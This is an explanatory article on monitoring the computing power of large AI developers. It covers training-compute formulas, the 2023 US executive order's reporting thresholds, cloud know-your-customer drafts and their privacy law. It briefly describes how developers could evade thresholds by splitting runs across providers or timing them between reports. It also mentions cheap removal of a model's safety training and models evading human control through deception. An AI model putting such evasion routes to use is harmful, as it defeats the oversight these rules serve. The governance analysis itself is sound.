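# Monitoring the computing power of large AI developers to encourage responsible development

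## What compute monitoring is and how it could shape conduct

Compute monitoring means collecting information on who holds the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI), how much of it they use, and what kind of work they use it for. Researchers use the word "compute" for both the calculations and the chips that perform them. Training the strongest AI systems takes so much compute that few organisations can afford it and it is hard to hide. Since about 2018, researchers have proposed that governments or auditors track compute. Many also propose that very large users take on duties, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities or protecting them from theft.

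The proposal depends on the technical claim that outsiders can measure compute fairly reliably and the political claim that knowing the amount gives someone the means to make a developer more careful. Its supporters have defended the technical claim at much greater length.

### Chips, clusters, training and inference

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. To train a language model, a computer works through text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. It predicts each token from the ones before it, then slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A training run repeats this over trillions of tokens. Running the finished model, for customers or inside the company, is called inference.

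Both kinds of work consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. Most of the chips that do this work are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but the chips also suit neural networks because they perform many simple calculations at once. The H100, a data-centre GPU from the American company Nvidia, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second.

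Even at that speed, one chip would take far too long to train a leading model, so developers network thousands of chips into a cluster that can work on a single task. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s announced by Amazon would draw more than 25 megawatts of electricity, before counting networking, storage and cooling.

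Training a model takes vastly more compute than generating a single answer with it, but generating answers for many users, called inference, can take a large share of a company's compute. Google estimated that inference accounted for 60% of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and Amazon's cloud division put inference at 90% of its own workload. The number of chips a company has therefore doesn't show how many it uses to train its next model and how many it uses to serve customers.

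### Estimating the size of a training run

The standard estimate needs only two numbers, the count of parameters (P) and the count of training tokens (D):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes two, because the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The European Commission (2025) gives the formula in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, as an approximation for large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, P should count only the active ones.

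Take a model with one trillion parameters (10^12) and 17 trillion training tokens (1.7 × 10^13):

C ≈ 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP

For comparison, Sastry and colleagues use an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth as much, for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4.

Someone who knows neither P nor D can reach the same total from the hardware. The Commission's other formula multiplies the number of chips (N) by the time they ran in seconds (L), their peak speed (H) and the share of that peak they achieved on average (U):

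C = N × L × H × U

If 20,000 H100s run at half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in its examples, they need about 120 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. One chip would need more than 6,000 years. This second route matters for monitoring because it draws on different evidence. The developer knows the parameters and tokens, while a data-centre operator knows how many chips ran and for how long, so an inspector with both sets of information can compare them.

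Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that renting enough compute for a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost at least $100 million. That estimate is very low because it was calculated from the smaller amount of compute used to train GPT-4. At the same prices, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $500 million.

None of these figures is exact, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%. A bigger source of disagreement is what to count. The annex includes the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples the developer discards. It leaves out exploratory research, failed experiments on synthetic data, and auxiliary models such as those that score a model's answers during training. It also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) had already pointed out that 8-bit and 64-bit operations make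 different demands on the hardware, and that the lack of a common standard made companies' figures hard to compare.

Training compute cannot be determined from a model's size alone. One of the Commission's examples is a small language model of 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. Another model with more than six times as many parameters took only slightly more than half that compute.

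### Why compute is easier to watch than data or ideas

AI developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, which a government could in principle track instead. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) was among the first works to argue that hardware is a better target for oversight, because its production is more centralised and it is easier to monitor and harder to hide. Sastry and colleagues developed the argument around four properties.

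Compute is detectable because a data centre fit for large training runs can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and its builders need permits and a great deal of electricity. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres of the largest class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. But an operator could build underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite picture does not show whether the machines inside are training an AI model or hosting websites.

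Compute is also excludable, meaning that its holder can keep others from using it. While one user occupies a chip, nobody else can use it, and a cloud company can cut off a customer. Nobody can control ideas this way once they are public. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is quantifiable, since anyone with access can count chips and look up their speed, memory and networking bandwidth. Capacity is the amount a cluster could compute in a given time, while training compute is the amount used to train one model. Capacity limits training compute, so a regulator that knows a company's clusters can rule out some training runs without seeing any of them. Talent has no comparable measure, and the available ones, such as citation counts, are crude.

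Finally, a few companies control the supply chain, so a regulator would have only a few places to start tracking where the chips go. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs, and the finished model, as follows:

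| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Finished model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the bottom row explains much of the interest in monitoring training. Once a model exists, a single copy can run on perhaps a few dozen chips, and someone can steal it or its owner can post it online. A model may also do damage inside the company that built it before any customer uses it. Rules that apply only once the product is on sale would miss such cases.

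It is uncertain how long the advantage will last. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability every year, chips get cheaper, and engineers may learn to spread one training run over many small data centres. Hwang warned that dependence on hardware might push researchers to find ways around it. Sastry and colleagues reply that the importance of these trends depends on whether the danger lies in an absolute level of ability or in being ahead. An ability that needs a giant cluster today will need a smaller one later, but as long as more compute keeps producing better models, the best models will come from the few organisations with the most compute. Monitoring can therefore keep track of the leading developers, but it cannot stop a fixed level of ability from spreading to people who use too little compute to monitor.

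### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues describe three things a government could do with compute. The first is visibility, which means finding out who is developing and using advanced AI, and how. Possible methods include reading public announcements, requiring developers and cloud companies to report, keeping an international register of chips, and using technical means to learn what kind of job a cluster is running without seeing the job's contents.

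Allocation means changing who gets compute. Governments already do this when they subsidise computing time for universities. A far more drastic idea is a public reserve that would buy most new AI chips and release them at a chosen rate. This would allow pacing, which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability.

Enforcement means preventing or responding to breaches of the rules. A government can do that with ordinary fines or by withholding chips. Sastry and colleagues also discuss designing chips that cannot join large clusters, that stop working without a valid licence, or that start a big job only after several parties have approved it. They call these ideas highly speculative.

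Monitoring falls under visibility, but the other two depend on it, because a regulator cannot withhold chips from a company it has not identified or punish a violation it has not noticed. The nineteen contributors did not agree on which measures would be desirable. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues' summary of the work, adds that several of the nineteen worked at OpenAI and that readers are right to suspect a bias towards developers' interests.

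### From measurement to conduct

Monitoring can change how a developer behaves only if someone measures the developer's compute, a large amount triggers a duty, someone checks that the developer has fulfilled that duty, and the developer faces consequences if it hasn't.

Compute use could be measured by the developer, a chip manufacturer, or a cloud company, which already tracks chip-hours to bill its customers. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) wanted governments to learn to do this themselves. They distinguish measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time to reveal changes. They argued that tracking where large amounts of compute are in use could give governments early notice of who is about to build a highly capable system. Their proposal was milder than later ones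 because officials would study what any customer could see, without privileged access to a company's internal secrets.

A duty triggered by compute might be to test a model, report on it, secure it against theft, or slow down. Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to examine. It also spares almost everyone except the largest developers, since no ordinary business or university laboratory spends hundreds of millions of dollars on one run. In 2023, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues proposed several such duties in *Response to the UK’s Future of Compute Review*, after an official review of Britain's computing needs had said little about risk. Companies would report training runs above a very high threshold, and perhaps one day need a licence for them. Cloud companies would verify the identity of the largest buyers of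 compute, using know-your-customer (KYC) checks like those at banks. Researchers who wanted a big share of a planned national facility would have to show that they were using it responsibly. The principle behind these proposals was that "large amounts of compute should come with large responsibility". Lawmakers in the European Union and some US states have since written compute thresholds into law.

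Brundage and colleagues suggested that an auditor could detect undeclared work by comparing the compute an organisation has with the compute it reports for a project. Suppose a company owns 20,000 H100s and declares one training run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. At half their peak speed, those chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so two thirds of the capacity is unexplained. The company may have used it to serve customers or run small experiments, or left the chips idle, but it could also have done one or two more training runs of the same size. To tell which, the auditor needs records of what the chips were doing, which is why some later proposals call for audited disclosure of how a company divides its compute among uses.

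A breach could lead to a fine, the loss of access to chips, or bad publicity. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that exposing a false claim does not guarantee that anyone will act on it, because the party in the wrong may be too powerful. Whittlestone and Clark worried that a government might set up a measuring body that never connects with the officials who make decisions.

Measurement can sometimes change what companies do without a legal duty behind it. Whittlestone and Clark give the example of Gender Shades, a 2018 project that tested commercial face-analysis systems and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM responded by updating its system. But Gender Shades directly measured what its researchers wanted companies to improve, whereas a compute total measures how much a developer is computing, which is little evidence of how careful it is. Two companies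 can each report 10^26 FLOP when one has spent months looking for dangerous abilities and the other has not looked. The Commission's counting rules do not require developers to include compute spent purely on evaluating a model or on red-teaming (attacking it to find its weaknesses), so this difference would not show up in the figure.

Total training compute is also only a rough guide to danger. Sastry and colleagues consider it a good high-level proxy for the risk from frontier general-purpose models but a poor one for specialised systems. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, surpassed human performance with less than 10^23 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss a biological model trained with that much compute. Small changes after training can also affect the risk. Researchers used $200 and one GPU to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model that its developer,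 Meta, had made available for download.

For these reasons, people who want governments to monitor compute usually want them to monitor other things too. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for compulsory reporting on hardware stocks, model capabilities and incidents, and for protection for employees who raise concerns. It warns that without this information, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

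Critics concerned about privacy say that computing records can expose personal data and trade secrets to the government that collects them and to anyone who hacks into its files. Others, concerned about competitiveness, say that reports and identity checks slow down a valuable industry, and that a leak would show commercial and foreign rivals how much compute they need to catch up.

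## The US reporting order of 2023 and its draft rules

The United States tried to put some of these ideas into law on October 30, 2023, when President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a long directive on AI. Seven leading American AI companies had already agreed to voluntary safety and security standards, but no official could enforce them. Most of the order dealt with matters such as consumer protection and the government's own use of AI. A few paragraphs in section 4.2 required the Department of Commerce to collect reports on very large training runs and clusters, and to draft rules for cloud companies with foreign customers.

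### What developers and cluster owners had to report

The developers' duties applied to "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

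A company can't be sure before training whether its model will fit that description. The order therefore set numerical thresholds, which applied until Commerce chose better ones. The reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. Whole-number operations counted as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching from one to the other. The lower threshold was meant for specialised models that may be dangerous at a small scale, although the protein model AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below it.

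A company above the threshold had to describe its current and planned training and the physical and digital security around it. It had to say who owned and held the model's weights (parameters) and how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests and explain what it had done to meet its safety objectives. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on these tests. Until then, the company had to report any tests it had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

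The order separately required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large cluster to report its existence, location and computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves.

### How large a cluster had to be

A cluster counted if its machines stood in a single data centre, communicated over a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, slightly more than an H100, the number of chips needed is:

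10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000

Chips rarely work at their peak for long. At 40% utilisation, this cluster would perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so the time it needs to reach the threshold for a training run is:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

A cluster just large enough to report could therefore complete a reportable training run in a month. A much smaller cluster of 20,000 H100s, at the same utilisation, would take nearly five months, which is a practical length for a training run. The developer would have to report that run, but the owner would not have to report the cluster. If the developer did not report the run, officials could not find it by checking their list of large clusters.

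### The reporting schedule

Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, handled the work. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, it sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent system and published the proposal for comment in the Federal Register (2024).

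Companies would have emailed the Bureau every quarter, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, to list the training runs and cluster purchases above the thresholds that they planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer, and seven days to reply to a request for clarification. A company that stopped doing anything reportable would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing the Bureau.

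A developer that planned in April to start a large run in September would have told the Bureau by April 15 and probably answered the questions before summer, months before training began. A developer that decided faster could have avoided giving advance notice. If it decided on April 20 to do a 29-day run and started on May 1, it would have finished before the next notice was due in July. Few companies plan a run of that size in ten days, but the largest clusters make it increasingly possible.

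The draft also dropped the requirement that machines be in one data centre, so an owner could not avoid reporting by dividing a fast-networked cluster between two buildings. It raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second. The Bureau specified that one multiplication plus one addition counted as two operations, and that peak speeds should exclude "sparsity", a technique that raises a chip's advertised speed by letting it skip some calculations.

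The order had counted all the compute used to train a model, while the draft rules referred to any single training run above 10^26 operations. The draft defined training to include fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main run, but did not say whether to add the compute from both together. A developer that used 6 × 10^25 FLOP for the main run and the same amount for fine-tuning could have argued that neither run was reportable, although the finished model had taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total.

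The Bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them rich technology firms, and noted that virtually no model then in use had needed that much compute. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours of work a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. That is a small burden for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) nevertheless questioned the use of compute thresholds.

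The Bureau recognised that the companies' answers would be "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store them. The law it relied on forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm the national defence. This protected trade secrets, but it would also have kept customers, investors and journalists from learning which developers had poor security or worrying test results.

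### A defence law as the legal basis

That law was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the president to make sure that American industry can supply the country's defence. It also lets the government demand information to study industry's capabilities. The Bureau argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already using AI and would need the most capable models to remain competitive. It said officials therefore had to know which companies were building these models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or disable them.

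The legal basis affected the purpose of the reports. The Bureau said the government might use the information to stimulate the development of models, invest in the defence industry, and make sure that safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate. It did not propose to stop a training run or refuse permission for one. The Act permits officials to inspect records and premises, but the draft's new section relied entirely on emails and written answers.

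### Know-your-customer checks and the lessons from banking

Because a developer that reports on itself can leave things out, some researchers also wanted information from the companies that rent out the chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended that the US government require identity checks on customers who buy very large amounts of compute. At the time, American cloud companies had no duty to verify their customers' identities. Export controls prevented Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting them through the cloud.

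Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers, because it would take business from American cloud companies and encourage China to build its own supply. They also thought renting out compute gave the United States more control than selling chips. Nobody can recall a chip after export, while a cloud company can see how much compute a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

They suggested an initial threshold at the amount of compute used for the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, which would have affected only a handful of customers. The cloud company would verify the customer's legal identity and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. It would ask what the compute was for and watch for use that did not match the answer. It would also report customers that fitted a government description of high risk, for example because the source of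 their money was unclear or because they wanted far more compute than the leading models required.

Egan and Heim borrowed the idea from banking, where its history is partly discouraging. American banks have had to report large cash transactions since the early 1970s, but regulators did not enforce the rule until 1985, and few banks complied. Then the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply. Customers also became more evasive. Some split their transactions to stay under the $10,000 daily reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring that Congress later made a crime, and others hid behind shell companies.

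AI developers could use a similar trick. If cloud companies have to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a customer could train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP at one company, then copy the weights to another and train with 6 × 10^25 more. Neither company would see a run above the threshold. They could detect the split by comparing records, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other, so Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance on this.

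Such checks can be expensive, as they are in banking. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim expected a much lower cost for compute, since a few large cloud companies would be checking a few large customers. Their estimate depends on keeping the threshold high, because a scheme that covered every cloud account would be much more like the one in banking.

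### Four roles for a cloud company

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worked out what else governments could ask of cloud companies. They compare them to airlines, which already carry out several kinds of security work for governments. The roles they describe, with the corresponding duties of an airline, are:

| Role | What the cloud company would do | What an airline does |
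|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft and attack | Maintains a security plan |
| Record keeper | Keep general records of who used how much compute | Keeps records of passengers |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities and some of their claims about their work | Checks passengers' identities |
| Enforcer | Limit or refuse compute to customers who break the rules | Refuses to let someone board |

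The roles partly build on one another. For example, to refuse service to an unlicensed developer, a cloud company must know who the developer is and how large its training run will be. The roles also differ in how much power they give a private business over its customers, and enforcement gives it the most.

### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company can learn a good deal about what a customer is doing without reading the customer's code or data. It knows which chips the customer rented, how many, for how long and how they were networked, because it needs this information to provide the service and bill for it. It also has basic technical data on how the hardware is performing. Heim and colleagues believe that companies could use these records to work out how much compute a job used and whether it was, for example, large-scale training or inference.

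A customer's bill alone gives the cloud company only an upper limit on the computation performed. A customer who rented 20,000 H100s for 90 days would be billed for 43.2 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour). At peak speed, the chips could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but at 40% utilisation they would perform only about 6 × 10^25. The customer would cross the 10^26 threshold only if utilisation averaged 65% or more, so the cloud company would need performance data to tell whether the run was reportable. If the customer had rented half as many chips, the bill would be enough to rule out a reportable run, unless the customer switched to less precise arithmetic, which runs faster.

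Telling training from inference is harder, because both can keep many chips busy. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how the chips are networked and how long they run, because these tend to differ between training and inference. A customer who knew the method could try to disguise the pattern, and Heim and colleagues list resistance to such evasion as an unsolved problem.

Without access to a customer's code and data, a cloud company cannot tell what kind of data the customer trained a model on, or whether the customer tested it for a particular dangerous ability. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide data from the machine's operator, makes it even harder to inspect a computing job. Heim and colleagues hope further research will let customers use the same technology to prove specific facts about a job while keeping everything else secret.

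### The draft rule for cloud companies

Commerce published its draft rule for cloud companies on January 29, 2024. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), combined requirements from two presidential orders. Executive Order 13984, of January 2021, called for identity checks on foreign customers because foreign hackers were renting American servers, using them for attacks and quickly moving to new ones. Biden's 2023 order added reports on foreign customers who train large AI models. The legal power for both requirements came mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows a president to restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency.

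The identity checks would have extended well beyond AI to any service that lets customers run their own software on rented computing, storage or networks, including free trials. Egan and Heim had wanted to check a few very large customers, but under this draft a foreigner renting one small server would have had to supply a name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. The cloud company would also have collected information from American customers to establish that they were American, but it would have had to verify only foreigners' identities.

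The reports on training were narrower. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the terms for these reports. A cloud company would have had 15 days to report a transaction that resulted, or could result, in a foreign customer training a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The company would have had to name the customer and its owners, estimate the number of operations, and give the expected start and end dates. It would also have had to describe how the customer protected its model weights and list any serious security breaches in the previous four years. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to send the same information to their American supplier.

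The draft counted awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge and allowed officials to infer that awareness if a cloud company deliberately ignored the facts, so a company could not have avoided the duty to report that way. In one example, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own cloud service. It has to report if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a large model. In another, a training project is too small to report at first, but becomes reportable when the cloud company learns that the model will be more capable than planned.

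The draft left the exact size of a "large" model for Commerce to announce later. Biden's order gave a temporary definition, which was narrower than the one for American developers. The customer had to use more than 10^26 operations to train the model and do so on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer who trained a model for five months on 20,000 H100s would have met only the first condition, while an American developer would have had to report the same training run.

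A company that broke the rule could have faced a civil fine of $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Deliberate violations could have brought a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. If banking is a guide, such penalties make a difference only once regulators start to impose them.

Many businesses objected. i2Coalition (2024), which represents companies that run internet infrastructure, warned of harm to customers' privacy and to national security, and others raised constitutional objections. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF, a think tank that supports technological innovation, agreed with the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American servers but predicted that the measures would be ineffective. Respondents to a 2021 consultation had told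 Commerce that skilled hackers would get past identity checks, and some thought the threat of restrictions would send foreign customers to cloud companies in other countries. These criticisms are more persuasive about the checks on ordinary accounts than about the training reports. A hacker who needs one server can easily invent an identity or go elsewhere, but few companies anywhere could supply 100,000 advanced chips to a customer with false papers.

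### What the rules required beyond disclosure

Neither draft set safety standards for AI developers, although the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the reports required under the September draft would be vital for ensuring that models met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". A developer had to report its red-team results and describe its protection against theft accurately, but neither draft required it to run a minimum set of tests, reach a particular result, delay a model that did badly or strengthen weak protection.

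Disclosure can still influence a company. Its managers may be reluctant to tell the government that they have done no tests for biological weapons, and the Bureau could have asked further questions about anything that posed a risk to national security. Officials would also have gained experience that could help them write proper standards later. But these pressures are indirect, and because the reports were confidential, only the government could have applied them.

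The cloud draft included ways to stop people from using compute. Commerce could have banned or restricted accounts held by foreign hackers, or accounts from countries where many of them operated. American cloud companies would have had to suspend foreign resellers that persistently failed to report. In the language of Heim and colleagues, cloud companies would have been record keepers, verifiers of identity and occasionally enforcers. But they would have enforced only against hacking and failure to report. A foreign developer could have trained an extremely capable model with no safety testing, and the cloud company's only specific duty would have been to report the run.

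Egan and Heim had suggested that if Congress or the government made safety practices compulsory, a cloud company's checks could include asking a customer to show that it followed them before providing a very large amount of compute. Heim and colleagues similarly proposed that cloud companies check large domestic customers and refuse those without a required licence. Both ideas need a separate law defining responsible development, which the United States did not have.

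### Developers with their own data centres

Reports from cloud companies are most useful when the customer is a separate business. Several leading developers, such as Google and Meta, own their data centres, and others have close partnerships with the cloud companies that supply them. When Google trains a model on its own chips, there is no customer to identify and no outside supplier to report the training.

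Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by classing its compute as internal. They would treat the part of the business that runs the data centres as a compute provider, with the same duties as any other. Egan and Heim also thought that such companies might keep records as cloud companies do. The records would then be in a standard form, but they would not be independent, because the people keeping them would work for the company they were supposed to check.

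Biden's order dealt with the problem by requiring developers and cluster owners to report directly, whoever supplied the compute. A company that trained models in its own data centre would have had to report its large runs and its large clusters. Officials could then have compared the two, as Brundage and colleagues had suggested. A cluster at the threshold, running at 40% utilisation, could complete about 12 runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year, so an owner that declared two would have left most of its capacity unexplained. The September draft did not require companies to report routinely how they divided their compute, so the Bureau would have had to ask them for that information.

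Even when a developer rented its compute, officials would not normally have received reports on the same training run from both the developer and its cloud company, so they could not have checked one against the other. The September draft covered Americans, American companies and anyone located in the United States, while the cloud draft's training reports covered foreign customers, meaning everyone else. Heim and colleagues recommended extending cloud companies' duties to domestic customers at the frontier, which would have given officials a second source on those developers.

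### Revocation and what remains

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order had been in force for less than fifteen months. The compulsory survey of January 2024 had gone out under it, but quarterly reporting had never begun.

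Neither draft rule was final when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* lists the September draft as a proposal, and AGORA's copy of the cloud draft had the same status in March 2025. The September draft existed to carry out Biden's order and lost its purpose, although a future president could still use the Defense Production Act to require similar reports. The cloud draft's reports on AI training also came from Biden's order and lost their presidential mandate, but its identity checks rest on the 2021 order, which Trump issued at the end of his first term and did not revoke.

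Later policy dealt more with where chips go and who uses them than with how developers behave. In May 2025 the Bureau announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export regulation. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that, once the rule was gone, no US export control would restrict renting out computing power through the cloud, even to customers developing AI in China. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give Commerce the power to restrict such rentals, by 369 votes to 22 according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*.

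A limited form of customer checking returned the same month. On January 13, 2026, the Bureau made it easier to export certain advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. To qualify, exporters must identify their customers' remote users in listed countries of concern, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The government therefore learns who is using the chips remotely, but the policy doesn't require a report on the size of any training run. Trump's own order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409 of 2026, gives the government a larger role in examining the most capable models, but on a voluntary basis. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order doesn't create a licensing system or require developers to get advance clearance.

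## Privacy and the US draft rule for cloud companies

Many of the businesses that opposed the draft rule said it would harm their customers' privacy. Lu (2025) made the fullest legal argument for this view in *Compute Monitoring*, after the rule had stalled. Lu accepts that the government may collect figures on how much compute people use, but objects to rules that would make cloud companies look at what their customers are computing.

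The argument relies on two amendments to the US Constitution. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable government searches, so a customer could invoke it against officials who obtain the customer's data. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, including the freedom not to speak, so a cloud company could invoke it against an order to write reports or software.

Lu's main concern about the draft rule was its emphasis on models' capabilities. A cloud company would have had to report a foreign customer's training run if the model could help with cyberattacks, but the draft didn't explain who would decide this or how. To assess the model's capabilities, the company might have had to examine the model or its training data.

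### What cloud companies promise their customers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market, and all three offer encryption, which makes data unreadable without the right key. Google encrypts all stored customer content by default, and Amazon has encrypted new files in its main storage service by default since January 2023. Customers of Amazon and Microsoft can also keep the keys themselves, so the cloud company can't read the files it stores.

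Ordinary encryption doesn't protect data while they are being processed. A processor normally has to decrypt data before working on them, and someone who controls the machine could then copy the readable version from its memory. Confidential computing prevents this by running the customer's job in an isolated part of the hardware that the machine's operator can't look into. Amazon's engineers, for example, can maintain its confidential machines only through a small set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data. The cloud company still has its usage and billing records.

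The companies' policies add further limits. Amazon promises not to use customers' content without their consent, and to disclose it only when a law or binding order requires it to. Microsoft denies its staff access to customer data by default. It also says it builds no backdoors (hidden ways around its security) and gives no government its encryption keys. Google's terms are looser because they let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

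A reporting rule would itself be a law requiring disclosure, so Amazon could obey it without breaking its promise. But cloud companies can't disclose data they can't read, and Lu fears that a government would respond by ordering them to weaken their protections.

### When a cloud company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. If a cloud company looks through a customer's files for its own reasons and passes on what it finds, officials can generally look at the same material without a warrant. But if the company searches mainly to help the government, courts treat it as a government agent and apply the Fourth Amendment to the search.

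Most of the relevant cases concern images of child sexual abuse. US law requires online platforms to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. Many search anyway, by calculating a hash (a short code derived from a file) and comparing it with the hashes of known images. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not acting as a government agent when it matched hashes, because no statute compelled it to. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), another appeals court accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had an independent business purpose for its searches.

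Lu concludes that the draft rule would not have turned cloud companies into government agents. It required them to report training runs they knew about, but not to scan customers' work. Officials could have treated a company as knowing about a run if it deliberately avoided finding out, but a company can take obvious warning signs seriously without searching every account.

A rule that made companies inspect training data or models would be harder to defend. There is no public sign that the leading cloud companies already do this, so they would struggle to show that they had their own reasons for starting. They could point to their policies against illegal and harmful use, but Lu doubts that this would convince a court if the inspections began only after a new law required them.

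Officials also may not look further than the company did without a warrant. If a program flags a training run as suspicious and no employee checks it, officials who open the customer's files may see things that nobody at the company has seen. Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant in that situation. In the child-abuse cases, the Ninth and Tenth Circuits found that officials had gone too far by viewing material that no employee had looked at, while the Fifth and Sixth Circuits allowed it. According to The American Spectator's *What Google Finds, the Government Sees*, another appeals court deepened the division in March 2026. A monitoring scheme that relied on automatic flags would face the same uncertainty.

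### Whether customers can expect privacy

Under the US Constitution, officials conduct a search when they intrude on a person's actual and reasonable expectation of privacy. A customer who encrypts data clearly expects privacy, but courts have not settled whether that expectation is reasonable for data in the cloud.

Supporters compare encryption to locking a briefcase, which courts recognise as a way of keeping the contents private. The legal scholar Orin Kerr rejected the comparison in 2001, arguing that encrypting a message is more like writing it in code or translating it, and that the Fourth Amendment had historically protected neither. Critics replied that encryption does keep people out as a lock does, because nobody can realistically guess a modern encryption key, whereas anyone can learn a foreign language and a clever reader can guess a simple code. Lu agrees with the critics, and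 adds that the Supreme Court has become more protective of digital data since Kerr wrote. In *Riley v. California* (2014), for example, it required police to get a warrant before searching the phone of someone they had arrested.

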